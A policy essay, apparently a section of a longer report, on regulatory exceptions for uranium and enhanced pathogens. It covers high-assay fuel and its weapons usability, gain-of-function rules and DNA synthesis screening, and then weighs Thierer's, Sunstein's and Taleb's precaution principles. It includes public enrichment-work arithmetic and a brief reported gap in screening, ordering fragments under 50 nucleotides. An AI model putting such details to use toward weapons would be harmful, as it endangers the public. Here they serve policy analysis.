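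The study is good evidence against closing all of a country's working reactors at once, but advocates sometimes draw a broader conclusion from it. It provides little evidence about how carefully a regulator should examine a new design, and none about weapons.

### From reactor fuel to weapons-grade uranium

Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Commercial reactor fuel is typically 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent. International rules treat uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more as highly enriched and directly usable in weapons.

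High-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, is more enriched than ordinary fuel but stays below the 20 per cent threshold. Some writers start the category at 5 per cent and others at 10. Most reactor designers who want it ask for 19.75 per cent.

It is tempting to think that fuel at 5 per cent is one-eighteenth of the way to 90 per cent. Engineers measure the effort differently, in separative work units (SWU), and the answer is much less comforting. They give each batch of uranium a value that depends on *x*, its share of uranium-235:

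*V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x* / (1 − *x*)]

Suppose a plant takes in *F* kilograms of feed and turns out *P* kilograms of product and *T* kilograms of tails, the depleted uranium left over. If *f*, *p* and *t* are the shares of uranium-235 in each, the work is

*W* = *P* · *V*(*p*) + *T* · *V*(*t*) − *F* · *V*(*f*)

A plant needs 218 kilograms of natural uranium and 193 separative work units (SWU) to make one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, with tails at 0.3 per cent. The table shows how much of that work is already done if the plant pauses at a lower enrichment level.

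| Enrichment | Amount needed to make 1 kg at 90% | Work done (SWU) | Share of total | Work left (SWU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (ordinary fuel) | 19.1 kg | 137 | 71% | 56 |
| 10% | 9.2 kg | 160 | 83% | 33 |
| 19.75% (most high-assay designs) | 4.6 kg | 174 | 90% | 19 |
| 90% (weapons-grade) | 1 kg | 193 | 100% | 0 |

Enrichment consists mostly of removing uranium-238, and far more of it has to be removed at the beginning. Enriching 218 kilograms of natural uranium to 5 per cent means discarding about 199 kilograms, while going from there to 90 per cent means discarding only 18 more.

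With ordinary fuel, the main proliferation worry is the enrichment plant rather than the reactor. A country that enriches its own reactor fuel has completed 71 per cent of the work towards weapons-grade uranium and owns the machines to do the rest. That is why the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent and limited the stockpile. A country that buys its fuel has no plant in which to enrich it further. So an advocate of light regulation can consistently want reactors to be easy to build and enrichment plants to be hard to build, at least while reactors burn ordinary fuel.

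High-assay fuel would bring a country with centrifuges closer to a bomb, because starting with uranium enriched to 19.75 per cent instead of 5 per cent cuts the remaining enrichment work by about two-thirds. The more serious claim is that a country or a terrorist group might be able to make a bomb from the fuel without centrifuges.

### The dispute over high-assay fuel

Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Science* that uranium enriched above about 12 per cent could be usable in a weapon, although the official limit is 20 per cent. One of the five, Richard Garwin, had helped design the first hydrogen bomb. Many proposed reactors would hold hundreds or thousands of kilograms of high-assay fuel, so a single reactor might contain enough for a bomb as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

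Kemp and colleagues base part of their case on history. In 1954 the Los Alamos weapons laboratory studied uranium at various enrichments, and the US Atomic Energy Commission concluded from the results that uranium enriched below 10 per cent could not be used in weapons in any quantity, but that uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent could be if there was enough of it. The commission therefore allowed exports of uranium enriched up to 20 per cent only in small amounts. Later security rules for domestic users exempted any quantity below 20 per cent, for reasons that remain secret. Kemp and colleagues suspect that the exemption seemed harmless because only research reactors used such fuel, and each had little of it.

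They asked Congress to order a new study by the weapons laboratories, with independent review. On the information available, they favoured keeping power reactor fuel below 10 to 12 per cent enrichment. If companies exceed that limit, large quantities of the fuel should, in their view, get the top category of physical protection, which requires guards to prevent a theft. The current category aims only to detect a theft early.

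Two months later, Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, accused Kemp's team of exaggerating the risk. Kemp's team had estimated the force of an explosion with a simple formula from the Manhattan Project. Cosgrove and Read replied that nobody had shown the formula works for material this dilute. If its limits are ignored, it also predicts a large explosion from uranium enriched to 6 per cent, which even Kemp's team considers impractical. They also thought Kemp's team had quoted a key witness selectively. J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Congress in 1984 that a weapon was conceivable down to 10 per cent, but added that the penalties were "quite tremendous".

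This is a good objection to the calculation, but it doesn't show that such a weapon is impossible. Cosgrove and Read concede that outsiders can hardly judge the difficulty without classified information. They support a new study but reject the expectation that it should lead to a lower limit.

Cosgrove and Read's argument about costs matters more for permissionless innovation. Kemp and colleagues had written that many designs could go ahead with "only modest economic consequences" if uranium enrichment were capped at 10 to 12 per cent. Cosgrove and Read traced this claim to a workshop on microreactors, a small niche whose economics don't carry over to other designs. They expect a cap to rule out the smallest reactors. Fast reactors, which do not slow their neutrons down, need uranium enriched above 12 per cent if they run on uranium. Their builders would have to give up or switch to plutonium,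 which might be worse for nonproliferation.

Some of the designs at risk are also unusually safe. One popular fuel consists of tiny uranium spheres coated in protective layers that can survive extreme temperatures, and reactors that use it can shut down and shed their heat without electricity. But the layout wastes neutrons, so smaller versions need more highly enriched uranium. An advocate of light regulation would point to these reactors as proof that old accident rules are out of date. However, the reactors also increase the risk of diversion because they put more weapons-relevant material into circulation.

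The American Nuclear Society (2024), the main American association of nuclear professionals, defended the existing system. It noted that research reactors around the world have used high-assay fuel for more than sixty years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It also objected to the United States changing the threshold alone, since countries had set it together through the IAEA. Its president repeated the objection in *Science* in January 2025. Maize reported in *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* that Kemp, Lyman and von Hippel answered that the research reactors used small quantities, whereas power reactors would use enough for weapons. They added that each country is responsible for its own nuclear security.

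Kemp's side has the better argument in that exchange, because a clean record with a few kilograms at a time is poor evidence about tonnes. However, Cosgrove and Read have a strong point about the enrichment cap, which would prohibit whole families of reactors because of a danger that nobody has publicly demonstrated.

Stronger protection would restrict innovation less than a cap, because companies could build what they like as long as they guard the fuel as if it were bomb material. Lyman (2025) has continued to press for this in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*. Stronger protection also best fits the exception light-touch advocates already make for uranium, since it controls a dangerous material and not the reactor. But it wouldn't stop a government that owned the reactor from taking the fuel, so for exports, advocates would still need inspections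 and some judgement about which countries to supply.

### Where US policy stands in 2026

President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power in May 2025. One required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. It also required the commission to rewrite its regulations and issue final rules by November 2026. Another order created a faster route for test reactors under the Department of Energy. These changes concern the risk of accidents and are close to what advocates of light-touch regulation had requested for years.

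In the other two orders, Trump directed the Department of Energy to make at least 20 tonnes of high-assay fuel available to private projects, and to offer industry surplus plutonium from the weapons programme for reactor fuel. So the administration loosened accident rules and expanded the use of weapons-relevant material at the same time, although the light-touch reply defends only the looser accident rules.

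Fuel is still scarce. In *Nuclear Fuel* (August 2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the supply of high-assay fuel might not meet near-term demand and that a ban on Russian uranium could also affect supplies of ordinary fuel. The Department of Energy has awarded $1.8 billion to two companies to build high-assay capacity, but GAO found that the department had not documented any analysis of whether its actions would be enough. AIER's account of the 1960s would suggest that a technology this dependent on public money is an odd example of permissionless innovation.

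The government has also made a nonproliferation case for expansion. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons programme and works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, dilutes surplus highly enriched uranium into high-assay fuel and helps companies build safeguards into new plants. In NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026), its nonproliferation office argues that a strong American industry strengthens its work abroad. This is plausible because a country that buys an American reactor must accept American conditions on how it uses the fuel, and might otherwise buy from Russia. But the argument depends on the fuel being safe to export, which is disputed. In January 2025 the agency said it was finalising plans for a National Academies report on the risks, but added that such reports are largely classified (NNSA 2025). The public may therefore never see the evidence that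 would settle the dispute.

Light-touch institutes appear to have said little about the proliferation side of these changes. Their writing on nuclear power is mostly about cost and delay. Every government already restricts uranium. The disagreement is over how enriched it can be before a private company must guard it like bomb-grade material, and Thierer's remark that governments justly restrict uranium doesn't settle that. He could accept top-level protection for high-assay fuel without contradicting anything he has said about reactors. If he opposed it as too burdensome, he would be weakening an exception he has cited for years to show that his principle has limits.

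## What did pro-innovation writers conclude about gain-of-function research after COVID-19?

Advocates of permissionless innovation usually list dangerous pathogens alongside uranium as exceptions, but pathogens are harder to control. Enriching uranium takes a large plant, whereas a virus copies itself and a small university team can alter it. Governments therefore have to decide which experiments to allow as well as who may hold the material. The debate over which experiments to allow became much more heated after 2020, because some people suspect that a laboratory accident started the COVID-19 pandemic.

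Most of the pro-innovation writers who addressed gain-of-function research came to favour tighter control of it, but they differ over whether that means a ban, an end to federal grants or an independent review. Most of them can agree on screening synthetic DNA orders, which does not restrict the experiments themselves.

### What the research is

Butler (2022), in *'Gain of function' research can create experimental viruses*, explains that "gain of function" refers to an ability an organism gains from a change in its genes. Taken literally, the term includes a bacterium that makes insulin. The dispute is about experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or kill more of the people it infects. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people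 do. Fouchier's team introduced a few mutations deliberately, and the virus evolved the others as the team passed it from ferret to ferret.

Supporters say gain-of-function research helps scientists develop vaccines and predict how viruses will evolve, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. If researchers find that a mutation lets bird flu spread between mammals, for example, health officials can look for it in samples from poultry farms and start on a vaccine early.

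It is difficult to write a rule that covers only the dangerous experiments. To test a coronavirus vaccine in mice, researchers may first have to adapt the virus to infect mice, which changes its host range. A rule against changing a virus's host range would cover that experiment as well as one that helped a bat virus infect people. An official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), quoted in Mind Matters' *U.S. Moratorium(ish) on Gain-of-Function Research* (2021), said that a ban on gain-of-function research would ban all of virology. This exaggerates, since many virologists only observe viruses, but a carelessly worded ban could stop a lot of ordinary work.

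### From a funding pause to a funding ban

In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the Obama administration paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with a review framework, under which a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services examined risky proposals before NIH funded them. But the panel saw only the proposals that the funding agency referred to it, and the agency referred very few. The same NIH official said that colleagues shrugged at the framework and carried on as before.

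The Biden administration issued a broader policy in 2024 that combined the rules for enhanced pathogens with those for other research that someone could misuse. It never took effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the policy was due to start on 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before. The order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a replacement, but the office took more than a year.

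The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out in July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for experiments that could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and that seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist drugs, changing its host range and recreating an extinct pathogen. Projects that might meet both conditions go to a new independent review body, which is supposed to give its recommendation within 90 days. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

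Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review panels, and the 2025 suspension continues until the agencies issue guidance and the review process is running. The suspension affects 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese version of a news report in *Science*.

The policy is much broader than Thierer's five-condition test, which requires harm to be both highly probable and catastrophic. Under the policy, a project needs review if experts would expect one of the seven outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood". Those outcomes include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity.

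Even the most alarming experiments would fail a strict version of Thierer's test. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory working on a virulent, transmissible flu virus had a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic each year. Fouchier replied that the true risk was many orders of magnitude smaller. The harm is improbable on either estimate, but if a pandemic would kill ten million people, even Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure implies an expected 1,000 deaths a year per laboratory. An advocate who wants to restrict this research has to weigh severity against probability instead of insisting on all five conditions.

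### Where the writers stand

Nobody has settled where the virus came from. Some scientists think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals, while others suspect a laboratory in Wuhan. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence. In June a World Health Organization expert group concluded that the available evidence leaned towards animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory because China had not provided the data it needed.

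Matt Ridley, a British science writer, has written the most about the subject. His book *How Innovation Works* argues that innovation depends on freedom to experiment. In *Viral* (2021), he and Alina Chan, a molecular biologist at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, set out the evidence for both a natural origin and a laboratory leak without choosing between them. Ridley has since become much more certain. In *The peril of playing with viruses*, he writes that the Wuhan laboratory "almost certainly caused the pandemic" and has since done more experiments of the same kind.

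According to that article's subheading, the research has no civilian application and its only products are weapons of mass destruction. If so, a ban makes more sense than a licence, because a licensing official would have no benefit to weigh against the risk. His request is more modest in *Virology poses a far greater threat to the world than AI* (Ridley, 2023), where he complains that there is almost no debate about regulating high-risk virology and agrees with Sam Altman of OpenAI that governments should coordinate more. There had been a debate since 2011, but according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, scientists kept it among themselves.

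Ridley's claim that the research is useless would justify a ban even if COVID-19 came from a market. But his writing is persuasive largely because it links the pandemic to a laboratory in Wuhan, so a reader who doubts that link will find it less convincing.

The economist Scott Sumner tried to separate the case for stricter laboratory controls from the dispute over COVID-19's origin. In *Which laboratory is responsible matters little*, a post on his blog TheMoneyIllusion, he quotes a review of 11 escapes of dangerous pathogens. The reviewer found that escapes that infected the surrounding community typically came from state-of-the-art laboratories and included six outbreaks of SARS. These known accidents are better evidence for stricter control than a disputed one. They are weaker evidence about gain-of-function research in particular, because a laboratory can also leak an unaltered virus.

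Sumner also mentions an argument by Tyler Cowen, the economist who chairs the Mercatus Center, that proof of a Chinese laboratory leak would badly damage the prestige of China's government. Someone who accepts this political point could support a ban, a licence or no new rule at all.

Reason usually argues that governments regulate too much, but it gave space to critics of gain-of-function research who said the government was too slow to regulate it. Reason (2025) reported in September that the White House had missed its deadline for a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers University who had briefly advised NIH on the drafts, told the magazine that there was no practical reason for the delay. The policy was about federal grants, so a libertarian could share his frustration without wanting any rule for private laboratories.

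Jason Crawford would accept a narrow ban on the most dangerous pathogen experiments, for reasons that do not depend on the origin of COVID-19. The Institute for Progress has focused on the supply of DNA. Its case does not depend on the origin of COVID-19 either, since screening DNA orders would not stop a laboratory from leaking a virus that its staff had collected from a bat.

### Rand Paul's review board

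Rand Paul, a Republican senator from Kentucky, introduced the *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) with the Democrat Gary Peters. Despite Paul's libertarian leanings, the bill would create a new federal agency, the Life Sciences Research Security Board. Its nine members would come from outside government, and at least five would be life scientists. No federal agency could fund high-risk research without the board's approval.

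The bill would require applicants to state, under penalty of perjury, whether their research was high-risk. If a project became high-risk after it started, the laboratory would have to pause it within 24 hours. The bill applies mainly to listed pathogens such as Ebola, Nipah and plague, and to any others likely to spread uncontrollably and cause at least moderate disease.

In Thierer's terms, this is soft precaution. The bill is more permissive than Trump's policy on the most dangerous experiments, because the board could approve work for which the policy forbids funding. But libertarians usually object to agencies that can widen their own powers, and the board could extend its oversight to more pathogens and whole categories of research by majority vote. It would also have the final say on what the bill's definitions mean.

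When Paul announced the first version in 2024, he claimed that such a law could have prevented the pandemic if Congress had passed it ten years earlier, according to TheBlaze's *Sen. Rand Paul proposes legislation to create security board*. That could be true only if the virus came from a laboratory, the work depended on American grants, and the board would have refused them. A laboratory origin is unproven. It is also doubtful that the work depended on American grants, because the Wuhan Institute of Virology had Chinese state funding as well as the American money it received through a New York non-profit.

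A better argument for the board, which does not depend on Wuhan, is that an agency that wants to fund an experiment is poorly placed to judge whether it is too dangerous. In *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Redfield and Moffit (2026) argue for moving the final decision from NIH to an independent commission. Robert Redfield was director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention when the pandemic began.

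The bill's Senate committee approved it 11–2, according to Senator Rand Paul's office (*Dr. Rand Paul's Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act Approved*), and sent it to the full US Senate without amendment in September 2025. It has not become law, and Paul will have to introduce it again if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

### Public money and private laboratories

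Paul's board would have no power over a company that paid for its own experiments. That makes sense if the objection is to state funding. Libertarians have long argued that taxpayers should not have to pay for science, as the biochemist Terence Kealey did in a 2013 essay for the Cato Institute. On that view, the government should stop funding gain-of-function research along with all other research, dangerous or not, but a private laboratory could continue it.

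The objection to the research itself is that an escaped virus endangers people who never agreed to the risk. That is true whoever funds the experiment, so the objection applies equally to private laboratories. Lawsuits could not replace a rule. spiked's *'The lab-leak cover-up is damaging science'* (2024), an interview with Ridley, puts COVID-19 deaths at seven million or more and the economic cost of the restrictions at tens of trillions of dollars. No company could pay damages on that scale. Criminal law would also help little, because it punishes people who make biological weapons on purpose, and a leak is an accident.

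Ridley and Crawford object to the research itself, so they should want a rule that binds everyone. When Paul talks about preventing a pandemic, he too is objecting to the research, but his bill only controls spending. He might answer that Congress can attach conditions to its own grants much more easily than it can restrict private research, and that federal money pays for most academic virology. That is a good practical reason to start with grants, but it doesn't justify leaving out privately funded research.

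The government acknowledges in a footnote to its July 2026 policy that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would take a new statute. For now, a university that receives federal money for life sciences must report its privately funded gain-of-function work every year. The government strongly encourages institutions with no federal money to follow the same procedures but does not require it, and warns that ignoring them may count against a future grant application. Any laboratory that holds certain listed pathogens, including a private one, must already register with the Federal Select Agent Program, but that list cannot include a virus that nobody has made yet.

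Ending all government funding of science, as Kealey would like, would create an awkward problem for libertarians who accept an exception for pathogens. The government controls most gain-of-function research through its grants, so without them it would have to regulate laboratories directly.

### The cost to vaccines and surveillance

Many scientists fear that broad rules will slow the work that protects people from outbreaks. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the July policy could make it harder for the country to respond to infectious disease. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Some critics want regulation. Lipsitch, who has argued for tighter rules for more than a decade, thinks the policy is so vague that it could turn out either too loose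 or too strict.

Paul's bill has met similar opposition. Koblentz, Gillum and Moritz warned that the original bill would slow the life sciences, and in *A Risky Review of Research* (2024) they concluded that a revised version's faults still outweighed its merits.

The suspended tuberculosis projects are the best evidence for this objection. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, so a laboratory strain is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. But studying how the bacterium becomes drug-resistant can involve producing resistant bacteria, and drug resistance is one of the seven listed outcomes. The government also stopped some research on antibodies.

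Defenders of the policy can point out that it explicitly allows work on vaccines and other medical countermeasures, directs reviewers to weigh their benefits, and provides for expedited review in a declared emergency. These provisions only partly answer the critics, because a researcher must still decide whether to spend months on an application without knowing how reviewers will judge it, and the safest choice is to study something else.

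The more radical reply is that society would lose nothing. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who worked on HIV at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, argues in MailOnline's *THE SAFETY OF THE WORLD IS AT STAKE* that gain-of-function research has no practical benefits. He writes that virologists have never predicted a pandemic. Before 2009 they were watching a chicken virus in South-East Asia, but that year's pandemic came from pigs in Mexico.

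Wain-Hobson is right about gain-of-function research's record on prediction, but the research could still be useful for surveillance. Even if scientists can't predict which virus will emerge next, they may be able to recognise a dangerous mutation in one that already has. American health officials have kept an inventory of such mutations in H5N1, drawing partly on laboratory experiments. But this benefit looks small compared with even a slight chance that making the virus more transmissible causes a pandemic. The scientists' objection is convincing against the breadth of the July policy, but not against Crawford's narrow ban, which would not affect tuberculosis research.

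### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories often order custom DNA from specialised companies, and scientists have known for more than two decades how to rebuild some viruses from such DNA. To screen an order, a company compares it with known dangerous sequences and checks that the customer is legitimate. Many of the largest companies already screen orders voluntarily.

In June 2026, a long list of scientists, executives and policy analysts signed an open letter asking Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders and keep records. The letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), came from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning think tank focused on technology. The signatories include Crawford, Alec Stapp of the Institute for Progress, the investor Paul Graham and Alex Tabarrok, who holds a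 chair at Mercatus and writes the blog *Marginal Revolution* with Cowen. Cowen, Ridley and Thierer did not sign, and neither did anyone from Cato or Reason, though that doesn't necessarily mean they opposed the proposal.

The letter describes screening as one of the least disruptive biosecurity measures, which is probably why so many advocates of light regulation accept it. Researchers do not have to justify their experiments to anyone, and most customers would barely notice the check. The signatories also worry that AI will make biological weapons easier to build, but they say the case for screening does not depend on any view of AI.

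The Institute for Progress published a plan for screening the same month. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists its goals for 2030. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. DNA should stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy, and criminals should not be able to find out which suppliers are lax.

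That last goal matters because a criminal who knew which suppliers were lax would go to one of them. Suppose that 80 per cent of suppliers screen their orders and that 90 per cent of those recognise a dangerous sequence. A criminal who had to choose a supplier at random would then face a 72 per cent chance that the first one would catch the order and could report it to the FBI.

The US government made DNA screening a condition of federal research money on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, and keep records for at least eight years. The rules also cover benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory and must not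 run any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. The policy replaces a weaker 2024 framework and takes full effect in October 2027.

Even supporters see gaps in the policy. Kevin Esvelt, the gene-drive scientist, pointed out that a terrorist could order many fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from different companies and join them, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the coverage in *Science*. Gronvall added that the policy does not apply to benchtop machines already in use, and that people can make a pathogen more dangerous without ordering any synthetic DNA.

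The largest gap, as in the policy on experiments, is that private buyers are exempt, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress would close this gap. The Senate version, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules for the industry. The American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that screening should cover every supplier and that security and innovation can advance together.

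Free-market critics could still object that established companies may like the rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counts such regulatory capture among the policy's risks, alongside deadlock in Congress. The House Science Committee's rival bill, *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, would rely on voluntary standards, which its sponsors advertise as biosecurity "without regulation". But voluntary standards leave careful companies competing with others that save money by skipping the checks, and a criminal needs to find only one company that skips them. Until Congress passes a binding law, a private buyer can legally order DNA from a company that does not screen its customers.

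## Does one principle explain the exceptions?

Uranium, bazookas, airliners and altered viruses have little in common, but at least some advocates of light-touch regulation accept control over each of them before anyone gets hurt. If one principle explains these exceptions, people can apply it to technologies the advocates have never discussed. Otherwise, the exceptions are a list of intuitions that anyone can lengthen or shorten.

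Thierer's five conditions are the obvious candidate for a single principle that explains the exceptions. The table applies them to one owner or operator at a time: a person with enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, a person with a bazooka, a laboratory that makes flu viruses more transmissible, the maker of a new airliner, and the operator of an ordinary nuclear reactor.

| | Highly probable | Tangible | Immediate | Irreversible | Catastrophic |
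|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private uranium | No | Yes | Partly: a bomb kills at once, but the owner must build it first | Yes | Yes |
| Bazooka | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: it can kill a roomful of people |
| Enhanced pathogen | No | Yes | Partly: an outbreak spreads over weeks or months | Yes | Yes |
| Large aircraft | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: a crash kills hundreds at most |
| Civilian reactor | No | Yes | Partly: evacuation starts at once, but cancers take years to appear | Partly: deaths are permanent, but land can recover | Regional at worst |

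None of the cases meets every condition, and all of them fail the probability condition. Thierer left that condition out of his main sentence in 2016. Without it, uranium and pathogens qualify if the timing condition is applied loosely, but bazookas, one of his two examples, still do not.

A kitchen knife meets and fails the same ones of Thierer's five conditions as a bazooka. Its owner will probably never kill anyone, but if he does, the harm is physical, immediate and permanent, though not catastrophic. The real differences are that a bazooka can kill more people at once and that hardly anyone needs one. Thierer would consider usefulness in the benefit-cost analysis that follows the conditions, so his exception for bazookas must come from that analysis.

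Reactors are hard to explain for the opposite reason. A reactor accident can do far more damage than a plane crash, yet Thierer accepts advance approval for airliners and treats nuclear power as the worst case of overregulation. He can object to how strict the reactor rules are without objecting to licences, but the five conditions give him little reason to worry less about reactors than about aircraft.

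### One owner or a hundred thousand

Suppose that each owner of some dangerous material has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is one death per owner, which is terrible for any product, and yet no single owner is at all likely to cause a disaster. Now suppose that 100,000 people own the material and that their risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is

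1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.63

or about 63 per cent. The harm is now probable, although no owner has become more dangerous.

| Number of owners | Chance of at least one disaster | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 300,000 |

An official who asks whether the harm is highly probable will therefore leave each owner alone but restrict the owners as a group. The group seems the better unit because a law covers everybody, but using it makes almost any harm probable. In a country with hundreds of millions of kitchen knives, somebody is nearly certain to die of a stab wound this month. The probability condition then excludes almost nothing, and whether a harm justifies restriction depends on the scale condition.

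Even when an official counts the whole group, whether the harm from a small group counts as highly probable depends on how far ahead the official chooses to look. Suppose twenty laboratories work on dangerous flu viruses, each with the 0.01 to 0.1 per cent annual chance of starting a pandemic that Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated. The chance that at least one of them starts a pandemic is 0.2 to 2 per cent in one year, and about 10 to 63 per cent over fifty years.

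Expected deaths per owner don't change with the size of the group, so they are a steadier guide. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, applies this reasoning to government laboratories and equates a 1 in 10,000 risk of a million deaths with 100 certain deaths. His most extreme example is a particle collider that the US Department of Energy started in 2000. Critics feared that it might create a particle of "strange matter" that could destroy the Earth, and one risk model gave only an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 for the chance of making such a particle. The report for the laboratory called this a comfortable margin. Johnson points out that the Environmental Protection Agency and the FDA, by contrast, often act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person.

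The collider figure was an upper bound, not an estimate, and the report later revised it to 1 in 100,000. Nobody serious thought disaster was likely, but under a strict probability condition, officials would have had no reason to ask for the calculation.

Thierer presumably included probability for the sensible purpose of keeping out speculation, but people devised precaution for cases in which nobody knows the probability. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, describes the usual trigger as serious or irreversible harm under scientific uncertainty. If a harm is highly probable, an ordinary risk assessment will justify a rule without a special principle. Even Giandomenico Majone, whom Thierer cites beside his conditions, would allow precaution when damage is imminent and irreversible "and/or" when scientists know too little about the causes to agree.

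Requiring a known mechanism would exclude speculation with fewer drawbacks. Physicists know how enriched uranium explodes and virologists know that viruses have escaped from laboratories, so both dangers would meet that requirement, while a vague fear that a new technology will somehow end civilisation would not.

### Catastrophe and cost

Cass Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle drops most of the list and focuses on the worst outcomes. In passages from *Laws of Fear* that Thierer quotes in his notes, Sunstein adds two limits. Officials need to consider expense when deciding how much precaution to take, and they should choose the cheapest means that achieves the end. As a third limit, he warns against precautions that cause catastrophes of their own.

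The principle explains the exceptions for uranium and pathogens well. It also helps explain why so many advocates who dislike regulation accept DNA screening, which is cheap and meant to prevent an enormous harm. The third limit supports Thierer's complaint about Japan, where closing the reactors to prevent deaths of one kind probably caused deaths of another. But the principle doesn't cover bazookas or airliners, because neither can cause a catastrophe on a national scale.

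A more general difficulty is that every option can carry a risk of catastrophe. Research on new pathogens, for example, might help to stop the next pandemic, but it might also start it. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, credits Sunstein with this objection to the ordinary precautionary principle. The objection applies to a narrower principle too, so officials must still compare the chances of catastrophe under each option.

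Some defenders of precaution try to avoid that comparison by acting only on dangers above some threshold of plausibility. Phillips-Robins replies that the threshold has to vary. A 0.01 per cent risk of a nuclear accident might be acceptable when a 0.001 per cent risk of a new pathogen escaping is not. Nobody can set such thresholds without estimating probabilities, and he thinks officials who have made those estimates may as well do a full benefit-cost analysis.

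Phillips-Robins quotes the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who think it misleading to put probabilities on pandemics or nuclear annihilation at all. He answers that people put odds on such things whenever they act. A commuter who says that nobody can know the chance of a terrorist attack on the subway, and then takes the subway, has bet that the chance is small. Phillips-Robins is right that officials cannot avoid such bets, but they may still bet badly. That is why he also wants agencies to defend their decisions in words whenever the numbers rest on tiny probabilities of huge losses.

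### Ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, go further and reject benefit-cost analysis for one class of dangers, those that risk ruin. They define ruin as a loss from which a system cannot recover, as when a gambler has lost all his money and can no longer bet. They treat the harm as infinite because ruin destroys everything that would have come later. Because small risks add up over many trials, they conclude that people should treat total ruin as inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it.

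They apply this drastic rule only where harm could spread through the whole system and a single event could outweigh all the others put together. Pandemics qualify, but heart attacks don't, since no single day could account for most of a year's heart attack deaths. Where the rule applies, doubt favours caution, because someone who distrusts the scientific models has less reason to rule out the worst case. Thierer draws the opposite conclusion, that thin evidence counts against caution.

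The claim about repetition, which also counts against Wildavsky's faith in repeated trials, is sound if the risk stays the same, but risks can shrink. If a danger starts at 1 per cent a year and people halve it every year, the total chance of ruin is only about 2 per cent, however long they continue. An advocate of trial and error could say that learning reduces risk in this way, although people would have to learn from events short of ruin.

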